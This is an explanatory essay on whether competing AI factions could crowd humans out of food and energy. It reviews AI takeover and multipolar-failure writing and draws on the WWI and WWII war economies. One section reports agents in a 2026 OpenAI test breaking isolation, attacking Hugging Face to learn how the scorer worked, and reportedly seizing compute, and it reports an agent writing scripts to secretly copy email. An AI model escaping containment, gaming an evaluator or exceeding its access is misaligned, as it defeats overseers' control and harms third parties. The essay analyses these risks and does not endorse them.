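# How an arms race between AI factions could starve humans of resources

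## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have described a disaster in which people run out of food, power or income because AI systems are competing with one another. In this scenario, several AI systems control land, energy, mines and factories. Each puts as much as it can into weapons and computing to keep up with the others, which leaves too little for people. This can happen even if none of the systems intends harm. No AI system today controls resources on anything like that scale, so the evidence has to come from war economies, famines and arms races among human states, from the current boom in data-center construction, and from theoretical models of economies that machines run.

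An *AI faction* is one AI system, or a group of AI systems acting together, that controls resources and competes with others like it. *Mobilization* means moving labor, materials and factories from civilian use to a contest with rivals, as when a car plant switches to making tanks. *Crowding out* happens when one user's demand for a scarce resource leaves less of it for another. Mobilization need not crowd anyone out, since an idle factory can start making shells without leaving people less to eat. Crowding out begins when the contest needs more than idle resources can supply.

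A detailed version of the story appears in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* ("multipolar" refers to a world with several AI-equipped powers instead of one). Companies adopt software that takes over the work of management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. People do well at first because goods are cheap. Later the firms no longer need to keep people content, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until humans cannot survive. The piece includes three versions of the story, which differ in which jobs go first and how banks and regulators respond, but all end the same way because the pressure to produce remains. The story illustrates well how harm could occur without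 a culprit, but it is much weaker as evidence that the harm would occur, since it doesn't establish how much land the firms would need or how quickly.

### Deprivation and deliberate killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. It separates them by whether anyone intended to kill, then divides the intentional ones by whether the intent was that of a state, an institution such as a company, an individual, or an AI. The resource argument belongs with the unintended deaths, alongside the paper's story of an economy in which solar panels are more profitable than crops.

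The distinction between intended and unintended deaths is hard to apply, even to Critch and Tsimerman's own examples. In the unintended story, some of the people losing their food supply turn to violent protest, and machines kill them as pests. Most of the others starve. In the story about states, drone fleets follow hard-coded rules of retaliation and keep fighting while the states' populations die out. Critch and Tsimerman count that as intentional because the original aim was to kill an enemy, even though nobody aimed to kill all of humanity. By the same reasoning, a blockade meant to starve an enemy's civilians is deliberate killing, even though its victims die of hunger. The resource argument covers deaths that happen because steel, electricity or farmland went to other uses.

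Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly separates deaths caused by the takeover itself, by the industrial expansion that follows, and by an active wish to kill people. It concerns takeover by misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose aims differ from what their developers or humanity intend. The author puts the chance that expansion kills a high fraction of humanity at about 25 percent, and the chance of mass death from an active wish to kill at about 8 percent, but calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. These figures are one person's guesses and should carry little weight. The distinction between causes matters more because the remedies differ. A faint preference for keeping people alive might stop an AI from building over them, though the notes list a race among AIs that cannot coordinate as an exception. The same preference would do little for people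 whose deaths made a takeover easier.

### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following.

1. Several AI factions hold real resources, such as land, power plants, mines and factories.
2. The factions cannot make agreements that bind them.
3. Each faction gains strength relative to the others by diverting more to arms and computing.
4. The inputs for arms and computing are ones that people also need.
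5. Nobody who is able to protect the people's share chooses to do so.

The shifting balance of power between AI factions makes it hard for them to agree to stop racing, even though capable AI systems might be better than governments at checking one another's promises. A faction that expects to be far stronger next year cannot credibly promise to honor this year's terms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A race for resources is a conflict in this sense, so better communication alone would not end it.

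Better information might still slow the race. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* ("x-risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival) includes the argument that parties race only while they are somewhat unsure who will win. If AI showed every side clearly where it stood, those with no hope of winning would have less reason to race.

But an agreement between AI factions would not necessarily protect humans. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws on the Scramble for Africa, in which rival European states negotiated the division of the continent and then extracted its labor and resources for their own ends, harming the people who lived there. So if AI factions bargained well, the pressure of the race would ease and each could leave humans more resources. Whether they did would then depend entirely on the fifth premise.

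*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) explains the logic behind the third by treating arms races as collective action problems, in which each party's choice is rational for that party but the combined result is disastrous for everyone. In the paper's example, military leaders believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AIs, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Leaders who see the war as a fight for survival may accept the 10 percent risk. Their opponents reason the same way, so no side gains much of a lead and everyone faces the risk of losing control.

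The resource argument has the same structure, with a harvest in place of that 10 percent, except that racing requires less sacrifice. An AI faction that does not depend on human workers loses nothing by giving up a harvest, whereas a human government loses something it needs.

In a modest example from AI Impacts, a company that switches to a safer but more expensive pesticide may only lose its customers to a company that doesn't, leaving nobody better off. Competition constantly produces results like this, but AI Impacts concedes that it knows of no case where the outcome was bad enough to threaten humanity. That is a good reason not to infer catastrophe from the mere existence of a race. It is weaker as general reassurance, because the competitors in every past race were groups of people, who needed food themselves.

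The fourth premise is empirical, and the overlap it asserts between what machines and humans need is partial. Computers need electricity, as do water pumps and cold stores, but they do not need topsoil. In the production-web stories, the resources that finally run out are the ones machines can do without. Critch and Tsimerman likewise mention pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines. The premise therefore has to cover what the factions spoil as well as what they take. It also has to assume that they operate where people live, and not in deserts or in orbit.

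The factions themselves are the most obvious candidates to protect humans. A faction that faithfully served human owners would respond to a food shortage by securing food as skillfully as it secures steel. The argument therefore requires either misaligned factions or a race so close that a faction that spared farmland would lose to one that did not. Governments could also protect people, but they may lose the ability to act. In the production-web stories, by the time people understand what is happening, the firms' facilities are well defended and everyone relies on them for basic needs. In one version, some countries loosen their rules early on to attract the firms, and stricter countries do the same or fall behind. When people later ask for a shutdown, governments could achieve it only by fighting a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them.

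### Price, command and occupation

A faction's demand can reach people in three ways, and what protects a person differs from one to the next.

The first is price. When visitors to a seaside town pay more for flats than residents can afford on local wages, residents move away, even though the town has as many flats as before. No one has broken a rule or taken anyone's property. AI factions that bought up electricity or grain would affect people in the same way, depending on what each person owned. Someone with land to sell might grow rich, while someone who lived on wages would have less and less money to bid with if machines did the work more cheaply.

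An authority that uses command takes resources without going through a market. A fire crew that needs water drains a farmer's pond without first asking the price. States at war do this on a large scale when they requisition crops, horses or trucks, sometimes paying a price they set themselves. Money does little to protect people from this, while political influence or a well-hidden store can help. People whom the authority has no reason to fear tend to have only the hidden store.

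Physical occupation can happen without any transaction. If a neighbor builds a tall house that blocks the sun from a vegetable garden, the gardener still owns the plot and has the same money as before, but the beans do not grow. This channel includes land covered by factories, sunlight intercepted by solar collectors, and a climate made unlivable by waste heat. According to a comment in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, development at the fastest possible pace would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. This is the hardest of the three channels to escape, because neither savings nor legal title restores the light.

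The channels often overlap. A state can requisition part of a harvest and bid up the price of the rest. An airfield built on a farmer's field prevents farming there, whether or not the state paid for the land.

### How far present systems are from the first premise

In July 2026 many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, acted together without permission. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing whether its agents could break into software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some took part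 in experiments that could have made them fail their own task, so that the others would learn from the result.

That comes fairly close to "a group of AI systems acting together". The comparison fails on control of resources, with one partial exception. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. METR's investigators did not examine that part of the incident. Even on Russell's account, the agents controlled only some of one company's computers, and had no mines, farms, power plants or economy under their control. In a smaller, later case, which OpenAI disclosed on November 18, one agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but it never ran them.

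### What to ask of each case

There are no AI factions to observe, so the evidence comes from historical cases and models. Neither gives a forecast, because the cases can show only how a mechanism works and the models only what follows from their assumptions. They can be compared by what the rulers, companies or machines diverted, who went short and through which channel, what limited the damage, and whether that limit depended on the rulers needing people.

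The answer to the last question determines how reassuring a case is. A government that needs soldiers and factory workers has to feed them, however little it cares about them. If that is why rations held up in some war, the same protection would not extend to people under a faction whose workers were robots. Other limits might still apply, such as a shortage of steel, a treaty that both sides could check, or a law that the stronger party had its own reasons to keep. The production web becomes deadly only once the firms no longer have to appease anyone. Human states have sometimes been in a similar position toward part of their own population, since a country at war needs munitions workers much more than pensioners.

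## Germany in the First World War: munitions against food

Between 1914 and 1918, the German army took men, horses, fuel and chemicals from Germany's farms. By the third winter, people in the cities were eating turnips normally fed to farm animals. The German government did not want its civilians to go hungry, which makes the case a close match for the resource argument. But Britain's blockade greatly complicates the comparison, because it lasted throughout the war and was meant to harm Germany.

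Germany depended heavily on imported food and animal feed before the war. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, estimates that the country imported 25 percent of its food. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2014) puts the share at a third, along with half of the animal feed. Officials had counted on a quick victory and, according to the encyclopedia *1914-1918-online*, had made no plans for shortages among consumers.

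### Nitrogen for shells or for crops

Most crops need nitrogen in compounds such as nitrates and ammonia, known as fixed nitrogen, because they cannot use it straight from the air. Explosives factories need fixed nitrogen too, because they make TNT with nitric acid. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort* (Travis, 2015) cites a German estimate that the country used 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913. Chilean saltpetre, a mineral nitrate, supplied 116,000 tons of that, and ammonia from gasworks another 92,000. The new Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, supplied only 4,000.

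Germany lost the Chilean half of its supply within months. A German squadron beat the British off Chile on November 1, 1914, but the Royal Navy defeated it near the Falkland Islands on December 8, and direct shipments of saltpetre stopped for the rest of the war. By then the army needed at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month. Its stocks, which included over 20,000 tons of saltpetre that the retreating Belgians had left in Antwerp, were not enough for a long war.

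German chemists found a substitute quickly. In January 1915 the government agreed to give the chemical company BASF a subsidy of six million marks to expand ammonia production. BASF's works at Oppau increased its output from 20 tons of ammonia a day in 1913 to 250 by early 1917. A second works, at Leuna, began deliveries in April 1917 and was making 400 tons a day by the end of the war. By then the two plants were fixing nitrogen at a rate of roughly 195,000 tons a year, nearly as much as Germany had used in 1913.

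But civilian officials deferred to the military, which took fixed nitrogen for explosives ahead of farms. Travis describes how this happened with cyanamide, a nitrogen compound that farmers could spread directly on the soil. By December 1914, Hoechst, a dye company that was also the main producer of concentrated nitric acid, had bought almost half the shares in one cyanamide works, which gave it priority for the works' output. Much of the country's cyanamide ended up in explosives. The large output of ammonia in 1918 also came too late for the harvests of 1916 and 1917.

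By 1917 the German cereal harvest had fallen to between 50 and 60 percent of its pre-war level, according to the League of Nations' *Agricultural Production in Continental Europe During the 1914-18 War* (1943). Yields fell by an average of 25 percent in districts that had grown 1.5 to 1.75 tonnes per hectare before the war, and by 43 percent in districts that had grown 2.25 to 2.5 tonnes. The highest yields had depended on large amounts of fertilizer and labor, so they fell the most when both ran short. This pattern fits a nitrogen shortage, but it doesn't show how much of the decline came from missing fertilizer and how much from missing workers.

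### Men, horses and feed

The League of Nations considered the loss of labor the most important cause of the fall in production. Of the 5.2 million men who worked in German agriculture, the army took about 3.3 million. By 1918 about 900,000 prisoners of war were working on the land, but they were not very productive. Women could not fill the gap as they did in Britain, because German farm women already worked the fields in peacetime.

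The army took draft horses as well, though the League thought this loss was almost certainly smaller than the loss of men. Cattle mostly stayed on the farms and went hungry. The average carcass weight fell from 250 kilograms before the war to 133 in the second half of 1918, and milk production fell by almost half. The blockade partly caused these declines, since so much feed had come from abroad.

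### The Hindenburg Programme and the turnip winter

At the end of August 1916, with the army under great strain at Verdun and on the Somme, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took over the high command. Hindenburg (1916), in *The Hindenburg Program*, argued that machines had become more important relative to human strength and that superiority in guns and munitions increasingly mattered. The Hindenburg Programme aimed to triple the output of artillery and machine guns and double that of munitions and trench mortars, with a deadline of May 1917 according to Weapons and Warfare. In December 1916, Germany passed the Auxiliary Service Law to try to mobilize and control labor.

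The Hindenburg Programme needed coal, trains and workers that Germany did not have. EBSCO's *Hindenburg Program Militarizes the German Economy* reports that officials placed contracts with little regard for price, transport bottlenecks developed, and industry took coal that would have heated people's homes. The effort did not give Germany a lead, because its enemies increased their own output of war materiel by even more, according to the online encyclopedia article *Hindenburg Programme*.

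The programme made that winter worse, but the food crisis began with a failed potato harvest, before the new contracts could have had much effect. Roads to the Great War's *100 years ago coming of turnip winter* (2016) recounts that blight after a rainy autumn cut the harvest to about half of the previous year's. Munitions production may have contributed to this failure too. Mental Floss' *Starvation Stalks Europe* reports that a common fungicide could have prevented it, but that copper, a key ingredient, had gone to the war industry. Mental Floss is a popular history site, and spraying might not have saved the whole crop in such a wet year, but the competition for copper is plausible.

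An extremely cold winter followed. The railways were short of coal, so potatoes spoiled on the way to the cities, and the authorities allotted each civilian two pounds of turnips a week instead. TUM estimates that adults ate an average of 1,000 calories a day in 1916 and 1917, 50 to 60 percent of what a person needs, and that average body weight fell from 60 kilograms in 1914 to 49 in 1917.

An average of 1,000 calories for the whole country over two years is hard to believe. The physiologist Ernest Starling, whose work the League of Nations used, estimated that food production in 1917–18 allowed about 3,000 calories a day per person. People on farms ate 4,000, which left 2,000 for people in towns. The 1,000 figure is more plausible as the official ration in the worst months, which people topped up with food from the black market or the countryside. Starling's average seems high for a country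 that had lost nearly half its cereal harvest. People were eating crops that would once have gone to animals, which explains some of the gap, but his estimate may still be too high.

### Deaths and the growth of children

In January 1919 a German newspaper claimed that the blockade had killed 763,000 civilians. The blockade was still in force, so Germans had a reason to overstate the toll, and defenders of British policy replied that the reports of starvation were exaggerated. Cox notes that the number is still disputed. Any estimate has to compare wartime deaths with the deaths expected in peacetime, so it depends on the peacetime trend one assumes. It also depends on whether one counts underfed people who died of influenza or tuberculosis.

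Cox found better evidence in school records. Doctors and teachers measured children across Germany every year from 1914 to 1924 except 1915, and the surviving class averages cover 590,088 observations. After adjusting for age, sex, region and social class, Cox found that children were 1.8 centimeters shorter in 1918 than in 1914. Their weight was lowest in 1919, at 0.57 kilograms below the 1914 level.

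Between 1917 and 1918, working-class children's weight for their age kept falling, while that of better-off children held steady or rose slightly. Cox takes this as a sign that better-off parents could buy food on the black market. Arms workers received larger rations and sometimes ate at work because the state needed their labor, but this did not protect working-class children as a group.

Working-class children recovered quickly after the war, and by 1923 they were taller than their counterparts in 1914. Cox credits foreign food aid, especially a Quaker program that at its peak in 1922 fed about a million children in a day. The height measurements leave little doubt that German children went short of food, but they are much weaker evidence of the reason, since a lack of milk affects growth in the same way whether a blockade or bad rationing caused it.

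### Blockade or misallocation

Those who blame the blockade can point to the quarter or third of Germany's food that came from abroad, and to the Chilean saltpetre that supplied half of its nitrogen. Britain and France also pressed neutral countries to hold back exports such as Danish dairy products, which left Germany badly short of fats. The timing also supports this view. Demand for munitions collapsed with the armistice of November 1918, but the Allies kept up the blockade until July 1919. American food did not arrive until March 1919, and children weighed least that year. However, farms had not recovered by then. Cereal and potato crops across the continent were a third below their pre-war average in 1919, even worse than in 1917.

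On the other side, Cox quotes the historian Niall Ferguson, who called the idea that Germany was starved into defeat "almost certainly wrong", and names the economic historian Avner Offer, in *The First World War*, among the critics of the starvation reports. A national food balance that German experts drew up during the war also favors the skeptics. The textbook chapter *Food Economics* reports their estimate that Germans had been using about 59 percent more calories than they needed. Without imports and with no change in habits, they would still have had about 20 percent more than they needed, though slightly too little protein. The forecast was of little use once harvests had collapsed, but it suggests that the loss of food imports alone would not have caused a famine.

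Starling's estimate is stronger evidence for misallocation, because it refers to food that Germany actually produced late in the war. If the average really was 3,000 calories, an even distribution would have fed everyone. According to the League of Nations, distribution was so uneven because farm families eat first. When a harvest shrinks, the part left over for sale therefore shrinks by a larger percentage. In the League's worked example for Mecklenburg, a farming region in the north, a 43 percent fall in production per person cuts the surplus for the cities by 60 percent.

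Price controls made this worse. Between 1913 and 1919 the milk supply of Munich and Augsburg fell by 57 percent, although Bavaria had only about 3 percent fewer dairy cows than before the war. The cows were giving less milk, but the League thought the supply fell mainly because farmers were selling a smaller share of it. Where governments capped the price of dairy products, farmers commonly kept their milk and made butter for the black market.

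The blockade and German policy both did serious harm, and a comparison with France helps to separate their effects. France was not under blockade and could still buy nitrate and grain overseas, yet its cereal harvest also fell to between 50 and 60 percent of the pre-war level. On land that had yielded 1.5 to 2 tonnes per hectare, yields fell by 32 percent in France and by 25 to 35 percent in Germany. The League warned that such comparisons mean little, because shortages of labor and fertilizer mattered to different degrees in each country, and France had a front line in its north. Even so, it is hard to blame the blockade for most of the German loss when French farms did about as badly without one. Unlike Germany, France could make up the shortfall with imports.

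Harvests in neutral countries allow a rough estimate of how much mobilization contributed to the fall in Germany's harvest. Their cereal harvests also fell, to 75 percent of the pre-war level in 1917. If wartime disruption of trade would have reduced Germany's harvest by the same quarter, mobilization accounts for the remaining 15 to 25 percentage points, or about 40 to 50 percent of the fall. This estimate is probably too high, because the blockade cut Germany off from fertilizer more thoroughly than the war cut off the neutrals.

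Crowding out covers the farmhands, horses, coal, copper and nitrogen that Germany diverted to the war, mostly by command, but not the food and saltpetre that the Royal Navy kept out. Hoarding by farmers is harder to classify, because it looks like simple mismanagement but farmers also had less reason to sell when factories had stopped making things they wanted to buy. The League thought this lack of goods to buy was the main cause of hunger in Russian towns, where nearly all of a small industrial sector had switched to war production.

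The blockade also made the crowding out worse. If Chilean saltpetre had still been arriving, the army could have had its shells and left far more nitrogen for the fields. Once the blockade had halved the supply, German farmers had no way to replace the nitrogen that went into explosives.

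## Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War

Twenty-five years after the turnip winter, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all mobilizing against Germany. At the height of the war, the United States spent a little over two fifths of its output on the military, Britain just over half, and the Soviet Union about three fifths. British civilians had dull but adequate food, and Americans lived roughly as well as they had before the war. Millions starved in the Soviet Union, which was much poorer than its allies to begin with and had lost its most important farming regions to German occupation. The differences in military spending are far too small to explain why civilians fared so differently.

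### How much of each economy went to the war

In *The economics of World War II* (1998), the economic historian Mark Harrison compares the military spending of six powers as a percentage of national income.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
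| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

German records for 1944 are unreliable, but Harrison thinks the share probably reached three quarters before the economy collapsed. The national figures are based on slightly different definitions of income, so a gap of two or three points between countries means little.

The Soviet row uses prewar prices, while the other rows use the prices of each year. The choice makes almost no difference for the United States and Germany, but it matters a great deal for the Soviet Union. By 1943, according to Harrison's *The Soviet Union* (1998), mass production had cut the price of weapons by 40 percent, while food prices in the markets where collective farmers sold their surplus had risen tenfold. A gun that had once cost as much as 100 loaves of bread now cost as much as six. Soviet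 officials calculated that defense took 38 percent of the country's material output in 1942 at current prices, but 57 percent at prewar prices. Prewar prices give a better idea of the physical quantities, because current prices also reflect how expensive it had become to keep civilians alive.

Military spending also includes goods from abroad, so Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, calculates two shares of national income, one for everything a country used in the war and one for what its own economy supplied. In 1941 Britain used military goods and services worth 55 percent of its national income but supplied only 41 percent itself. In 1944 the United States used 47 percent and supplied 54 percent. These percentages are somewhat higher than those in the table because they leave depreciation and indirect taxes out of national income. Much of the difference between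 what each country used and what it supplied came from Lend-Lease, through which the United States sent its allies arms, food and other supplies. Adding up the Allies' military budgets counts those goods twice.

Germany took its outside resources from the countries it had conquered. In 1942 and 1943 these resources were worth about a sixth of its national income, and by 1944 it also had 7.5 million prisoners of war and forced foreign laborers. France, the Netherlands and Norway lost 30 to 40 percent of their wartime output to the occupiers. So people outside Germany bore part of the civilian hardship caused by its military effort.

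### Britain

Before the war Britain imported 20 million long tons of food a year, including about 70 percent of its cereals and fats, and its livestock depended on imported feed. That made it more vulnerable than Germany had been in 1914. German submarines tried to cut off Britain's imports, as the Royal Navy's blockade had done to Germany in the First World War. But Harrison points out that Britain mobilized without any major breakdown in its food or power supplies.

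A good part of the resources for the war still came from lower consumption. Consumption fell from 79 percent of national spending in 1938 to 52 percent in 1943. Output rose by 27 percent over the same years, which implies that people consumed about 16 percent less in real terms. This estimate assumes that consumer prices rose at about the same rate as other prices, as Harrison found they did. Without the growth in output, consumption would have fallen much more. Britain had begun the war with idle workers and factories, and growth supplied just over half of the domestic resources needed for the war between 1939 and 1943.

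British food rationing began on January 8, 1940. According to *The Kitchen Front*, each person could buy four ounces of bacon or ham a week, four of butter and twelve of sugar. Meat was rationed from March, by price instead of weight. The British Geriatrics Society's *As We Once Were* puts the lowest weekly ration at four ounces of butter, four of bacon and ham, eight of sugar, one of cheese and a shilling's worth of meat. By ordinary food values, the butter, bacon, sugar and cheese provided a little over 300 calories a day. People filled up on bread and vegetables, which were still unrationed in 1942, if the shops had them. The British diet therefore lost more of its fat, sugar and variety than of its calories. Lemons and bananas disappeared, and a black market thrived.

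The government set these rations per head, so a pensioner could claim as much bacon as a shipbuilder. It could do this, and leave bread unrationed, because the country had enough grain.

Harrison explains the system's success more convincingly than *The Kitchen Front*, which gives most of the credit to the patriotism and resourcefulness of housewives. They surely helped, but German housewives in 1917 were resourceful too. Harrison argues that a rich country has the transport, shops and administrators to run a ration system well. Britain also grew more of its own calories and, above all, kept access to the rest of the world. Net imports equalled 17 percent of national income in 1940 and still about 10 percent in 1943. Over the whole war they came to more than a year's prewar national income, and Lend-Lease was the main source of credit. By 1944 almost 40 percent of Britain's armaments came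 from overseas, which left more British workers free to meet civilian needs.

This applies only to people living in Britain. Bengal, which belonged to the same war effort, had a famine in 1943.

### The United States

Because the American economy had so many idle workers and factories in 1940, it could raise output 59 percent by 1944. Harrison estimates that economic growth covered about two thirds of the increase in war spending between the outbreak of war and the peak in spending. That part of the mobilization did not take resources from civilians.

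But the slack had begun to disappear before the United States entered the war. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) points out that manufacturing output doubled between 1938 and 1941. Some of that was a rebound from the steep recession of 1937–38. The military took only 2 percent of output in 1940 and 11 percent in 1941, so war orders can explain only part of the increase. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, less idle capacity remained, and factories increasingly had to switch from civilian goods to arms.

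Many executives resisted that switch because, as Christopher Tassava explains, they feared losing customers to competitors that kept making consumer goods. Competition between firms slowed the mobilization, whereas in the production-web stories it drives the economy away from human needs. It had a different effect in the United States because consumers had money to spend, and a firm that stopped serving them would lose sales.

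Economists disagree about whether Americans' consumption rose during the war. *The United States*, a chapter in the 1998 volume that Harrison edited, reports that people at the time spoke of a "production miracle", and Harrison's 1988 article concludes that household consumption continued to rise. The economist Robert Higgs, in *Wartime Prosperity* (1992), calls the belief in wartime prosperity ill-founded. He argues that the United States had a command economy during the war, so the usual statistics do not mean what they do in peacetime.

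Under price controls, official figures can understate price increases and so overstate consumption. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people spend 30 percent more on clothes while official prices rise by 20 percent. Statisticians will conclude that people bought about 8 percent more clothing. But if the clothes wear out sooner, or shoppers pay extra under the counter, the true price increase might be 35 percent, which would mean that people got about 4 percent less.

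According to a VoxEU commentary that sides with Higgs, consumption per head did not change between 1941 and 1944, even at official prices. Americans were also working longer hours. Part of the disagreement may come from population growth, since total consumption could rise while each person had no more than before.

Harrison's own figures also suggest that civilians gave something up. At constant prices, the military took 45 percent of output in 1944, which left about 15 percent less for everything else than in 1941. Households did not bear all of this reduction, because businesses stopped replacing worn-out equipment. *Wartime Socialization of Investment* (Higgs, 2004) cites official data in which net private investment from 1942 to 1945 was minus $6.2 billion. The government invested a net $99.4 billion, but Higgs thinks most of that had little value beyond winning the war.

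Cullen and Fishback (2006), in *Did Big Government's Largesse Help the Locals*, compared retail sales in places that received different amounts of war spending per person. They found that the spending had virtually no effect on growth in sales per person between 1939 and several postwar years. This is evidence against a lasting consumer boom, but it cannot show what happened in 1943.

Higgs is probably right that the typical American was no better off in 1944 than in 1941, and may have been somewhat worse off. For the resource argument, though, the difference is small, since the dispute is over whether people had slightly more or slightly less than in a fairly good year, and neither side thinks they went hungry.

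### The Soviet Union

In 1938 the Soviet Union produced $2,150 per person in 1990 dollars, compared with $6,134 in the United States and $5,983 in Britain. It had no idle capacity, and by 1940 the military was already using 17 percent of output. Germany invaded in June 1941. Within about a year the Soviet Union had lost 1.9 million square kilometers of land, where 85 million people had lived at the start of 1939.

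The army also took men, horses and machinery from the countryside that remained under Soviet control. Women made up four fifths of collective farmers by the end of the war and did most of the basic work by hand. The government wanted more soldiers and factory workers, but it had to leave millions of people on the land because Soviet farming was so unproductive.

Soviet output was 34 percent lower in 1942 than in 1940. The military share of output rose from 17 to 61 percent over the same period, so output for all other purposes fell by about 69 percent. (The printed edition of the 1998 book overstated Soviet output because of a spreadsheet error, which Harrison corrected in *Economics of WW2*, a page of data for the book.)

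By a rough calculation, mobilization caused between half and about three quarters of the fall in Soviet civilian output, and the invasion caused the rest. If the military had kept to 17 percent of the smaller economy left after the invasion, civilian output would have fallen by only 34 percent, half the actual decline. If the military share had instead risen to 61 percent of the undamaged 1940 economy, the fall would have been about three quarters as large as it was. Allied aid made up a little of the loss, and fewer people on Soviet-held territory had to share what remained.

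By 1942 investment in the Soviet Union had stopped and total consumption was half its 1940 level. Consumption per head was about 40 percent below the prewar level, which rearmament had already been holding down. The British had cut their consumption by less than half as much, from a far higher standard of living.

About half of the population, mainly soldiers and state employees, received official rations. Harrison describes how the authorities set the amount according to a person's economic role and status. Bread, which Britain had left off the ration, supplied 80 to 90 percent of the calories and protein. People did not always get the official amounts, and even these could keep alive only a privileged minority of essential workers. Everyone else needed a vegetable plot or had to buy from farmers at prices that reached ten times the prewar level, while state wages rose only modestly. Some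 farm households did well from these sales and in 1942 saved nearly two fifths of their cash income, partly because there was so little to buy. Most collective farmers lived on their own plots and whatever the state left them of the harvest.

Millions of people starved. Donald Filtzer studied deaths from starvation in industrial regions far behind the front, on which war production depended. His study appears in *Hunger and War*, a collection of essays he edited with Wendy Goldman, which Michael Haynes reviews in *The USSR Home Front and World War II*. A larger ration improved a worker's chances, but food was so scarce that even useful workers could starve. The famine in Leningrad had a different cause, since the German army had surrounded the city and meant to starve its inhabitants. Those deaths belong with deliberate killing, as do deaths from a blockade.

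Soviet mobilization had gone too far even for military purposes. Factories were producing tanks while supplies of steel, coal and electricity collapsed. By the winter of 1941 Soviet leaders understood that they also had to revive the civilian economy, but they had almost no resources to do so until late in 1942. Allied aid added about 5 percent to Soviet resources in 1942 and about 10 percent in both 1943 and 1944. According to *The USSR and Total War* (Harrison, 2005), Stalin told Khrushchev several times that the country would have lost the war without this aid.

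### The same share in a rich and a poor country

Harrison argues that a rich country can commit half or more of its output to war more easily than a poor one, because it has a larger surplus over basic subsistence. Let *y* be output per person, *m* the military share, and *s* what it takes each year to keep a person alive and replace worn-out tools and buildings. Civilians can get by, on average, only if

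(1 − *m*) × *y* ≥ *s*, which means that *m* ≤ 1 − *s*/*y*.

Suppose every country gives 60 percent of its output to the military and *s* is $800. The output figures are Harrison's for 1938, in 1990 dollars.

| | Output per person | Left after 60 percent | Largest share that leaves $800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6,134 | $2,454 | 87% |
| Britain | $5,983 | $2,393 | 87% |
| Japan | $2,356 | $942 | 66% |
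| Soviet Union | $2,150 | $860 | 63% |
| Soviet Union, if output per person falls by a fifth | $1,720 | $688 | 53% |

Americans would have had three times what they needed to survive, even with a military share well above the real one. The Soviet Union would have had almost no margin, and a moderate fall in output would have removed it. The exact limits depend on the assumed requirement, and at $400 the Soviet limit would be 81 percent. The calculation slightly understates every country's margin, because part of the military budget feeds soldiers.

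People can also starve in a country that has enough food on average, as they could in Germany in 1917. If the Soviet Union has $860 left per person and a third of the population gets $1,200 each, the other two thirds have only about $690 each. When the average is barely above what people need to survive, even a little inequality can cause starvation.

Poor countries were also more at risk of farmers no longer selling food because they found little to buy, which had left Russian towns hungry in the First World War. Harrison finds that Russia's economy collapsed first in that war, then Austria-Hungary's and finally Germany's, in order from poorest to richest. In the Second World War, Japan's military share jumped from 43 to 76 percent in one year, and its economy collapsed soon after. The Soviet Union avoided this because it did not depend on farmers' willingness to sell. In the 1930s it had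 built a system for taking their grain by force, which caused terrible suffering. During the war, that system kept soldiers and factory workers supplied and shifted some of the hunger to the countryside.

### What protected people, and whether it would last

Britain and the United States had far more than their people needed to survive. The British, American and Soviet governments also needed workers and soldiers, which limited how much they could take from civilians.

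Britain seems to have been able to sustain at most one soldier and one defense worker for every two workers who produced food, clothing and other necessities for them. With more soldiers than that, either the defense workers would have lacked necessities or the soldiers would have lacked weapons. In March 1941 Churchill capped the ground forces at two million. The Soviet Union reached a similar limit more painfully. Harrison suggests that in 1942 it could not produce enough both to replace the army's losses and to maintain its civilian population and equipment. It gave priority to replacing the army's losses, and the population shrank.

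The Soviet state also needed people to cooperate, and Harrison's 2005 chapter uses a simple model to explain why they mostly did. It calls people who serve the war effort "mice" and people who steal from it "rats", and assumes that everyone chooses whichever role benefits them more. Stealing is rewarding when there are few rats. As more people steal, there is less left to take and a greater risk of punishment, so the number of rats settles at a level the country can withstand. But each theft also makes defeat a little more likely. Beyond a certain number of rats, people expect defeat and steal whatever they hope to keep under the next ruler, and the war effort collapses.

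Harrison thinks the Soviet Union came near this point in 1942, though he can't measure how near. Allied aid helped keep it from reaching that point by making loyalty more rewarding, and Hitler helped by offering Russians almost nothing for changing sides. Stalin relied heavily on punishment, including execution for stealing food. Fear could partly replace food as a way to keep people working, so the need for workers protected them less than it might seem, even when the workers were human.

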